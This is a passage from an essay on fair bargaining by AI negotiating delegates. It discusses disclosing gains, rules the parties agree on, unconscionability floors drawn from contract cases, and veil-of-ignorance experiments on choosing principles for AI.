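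Competition between suppliers would help only partly. A buyer who dislikes one company's idea of fairness can switch to another company's delegate, but can't choose the seller's delegate, which affects the price just as much.

A very large supplier might also owe the public the kind of justification that Rawls demanded of a society's basic institutions. Scholars disagree about whether private companies count among those institutions. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only institutions with the legal power to coerce, while others look at how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. By the broader standard, there would be a good case for including a company whose delegates negotiated most of a country's wages and rents. The company would then have to justify its policy whether it left prices alone or equalised gains, because either policy would govern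 millions of people who hadn't chosen it.

### Showing the gap without moving it

A system could tell the parties how large the gap is and let them decide what to do. This respects disagreement about equality better than adjusting the price does, because a follower of Nozick can ignore the number.

The display still requires choosing a measure. "The seller gains $120 more" and "the seller gains four times as much" describe the same sale, but the first emphasizes what Kolm called the leftist comparison and the second the rightist one. The information can also change the deal, as knowing both prizes did in Roth and Murnighan's experiment.

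Timing is a bigger problem, because a buyer who learns the gap before signing can use it to work out the seller's limit, just as they could from a neutral's midpoint proposal, and then offer far less. A system should therefore show the gap in a particular deal only after the deal is final, and only if both parties have agreed to disclose it. Before that, it could show averages from past sales, which reveal much less about any one person.

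### Letting the parties choose the rule

The third step of the objection fails if both parties agree on a rule before they bargain. Elena and Farid might choose equal sharing, proportional sharing or ordinary haggling, and the system would carry out their decision.

Choosing a rule can turn into another bargain. Elena gets $450 under one rule and $400 under the other, so she has $50 at stake. If each party held out for the rule they preferred, the system could average the two results and give Elena $425 and the other party $175, but neither would have chosen that rule. The stronger party could also insist on the rule it prefers. For example, a large employer might refuse to negotiate with any applicant who wanted equal gains.

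People are more likely to agree to correction if they decide early, for example when they join a marketplace and don't yet know how often they will be in the strong position. A dealer whose delegate will nearly always be the better one would still refuse, but agreement among everyone else would cover many bargains.

The marketplace also needs a default for people who never choose, and many people keep the default. When users disagree, ordinary haggling is the most defensible default because it doesn't require the system to take money from one person to serve a principle that person may reject. But haggling can leave weaker parties with bad deals, so it needs a limit on how bad those deals can be.

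### A floor against exploitation

Contract law has such a limit. Courts in the United States can refuse to enforce a deal they find "unconscionable". They usually look for both a defect in how the parties reached the agreement, such as hidden terms or the lack of a real choice, and extremely one-sided terms. According to an official comment on the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted, the aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to undo the effects of superior bargaining power.

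In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a couple on welfare had agreed to pay $900 for a freezer worth at most $300. Credit charges and other extras raised the total to $1,234.80. A New York court found the contract unconscionable and let the couple keep the freezer for the $619.88 they had already paid. The seller still received more than twice what the freezer was worth, so the court stopped an abuse without equalising the parties' gains.

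The Supreme Court of Canada applied the idea to a platform in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). A food-delivery driver would have had to pay about US$14,500 in fees to begin arbitration against Uber, close to a year's income from the work. The majority held that a contract can be unconscionable even if the stronger side didn't knowingly take advantage of the weaker one. This precedent is useful for AI delegates because a delegate could exploit a desperate person without anyone at the company intending it.

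A bargaining system could copy this two-part test. For the desperate buyer who would pay up to $900 for a bicycle that usually sells for $540, the system might block any price above $675, which is 25% more than usual, when it has evidence that the buyer has no practical alternative. It would then block a price of $850 but allow the $560 price, leaving the utility gap at $120.

More people could accept such a floor than could accept equal gains. It fits Frankfurt's concern with having enough, and luck egalitarians would welcome it when the buyer isn't to blame for the emergency. Even Nozick thought no one could take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they liked. But he wouldn't have extended this to an ordinary bicycle sale, and the 25% figure is as open to dispute as any other. The legal scholar Richard Epstein warned in 1975 that courts that strike down harsh terms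 may lead sellers to stop offering credit to poor customers, or to charge them more in other ways. A delegate that can't charge a desperate buyer more than $675 might likewise choose a buyer who is easier to deal with.

The floor also doesn't prevent the small losses that a weaker delegate can cause on every purchase, because none of them comes near the limit. Published averages and equally good delegates would do more to reduce those losses.

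### Principles chosen behind a veil of ignorance

Under Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose principles without knowing their own position. Weidinger and colleagues tested whether this could be a fair way to choose principles for AI in five online studies with a total of 2,508 participants.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The other three members were bots, although most participants believed they were people. The four were randomly assigned to fields that ranged from sparse to dense. An AI assistant could also harvest trees, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. It could either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had dense fields. Participants in the control condition knew their field before choosing, while the others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without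 knowing which field they had.

In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off. The odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high in the first study and between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. Multiplying the odds by 2.6, as in the second study, would raise a 50% chance to about 72%.

Choices made behind the veil also tended to last. After the harvest, participants received a new position and said which principle they would want next time. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have earned more by switching. Within this group, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. This is encouraging for anyone who wants rules that people will still accept when they cost them money.

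Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil works by making people think about fairness and not merely about their own risk. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants explained their choices afterwards, so some may have chosen a principle for other reasons and then justified it by appealing to fairness. In the fifth study, the veil no longer had a detectable effect when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", though participants could still see charts of the results.

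People behind a veil can also favour a different principle. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found that people who reasoned behind a veil became more willing to maximise the total good, for example by saving more lives. Their dilemmas were very different from a tree harvest, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that the principle people favour depends on the question they face behind the veil.

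For bargaining, the biggest limitation is that nobody in the harvest had to give anything up. The assistant added trees to somebody's total, much as a neutral might give a newly found $30 to the party who had gained less, whereas lowering the bicycle's price from $560 to $500 takes $60 from the seller. Helping the worst-off also differs from equalising gains, and could mean raising the price above $560 if the seller were the poorer of the two.

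The harvest studies also gave participants few principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing equal benefits for everyone, along with hybrid principles that guarantee a minimum and otherwise maximise the total. Earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found support for such hybrids. The participants in the harvest studies lived in the United Kingdom, and in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, the researchers say they would like to see the experiment repeated in a wide range of cultures. Views about luck differ so much between countries that the results might not hold elsewhere.

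A more basic criticism is that the veil ignores too much of real life. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a philosophy text, grants that this has merit but defends the veil as a way to stop people's own interests from biasing their judgement. Nozick's version is harder to answer. He argued that people who know nothing about who made or earned what will divide things as if they had fallen from heaven, so they can't arrive at a principle based on how people came to own those things. Such a principle would hardly apply to the harvest, where the fields were assigned by chance, but it could matter in a sale, where the seller owns the bicycle and may have repaired it.

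The veil therefore favors some accounts of fairness over others, and it can't replace the consent of someone who rejects it. It could still help a marketplace choose its default. Before assigning roles, the marketplace could offer a large and varied group of users a choice between equal gains, proportional shares, ordinary haggling, and haggling with a floor, and then let them trade under the rule they picked. Users who disliked the winning rule would need a way to opt out.
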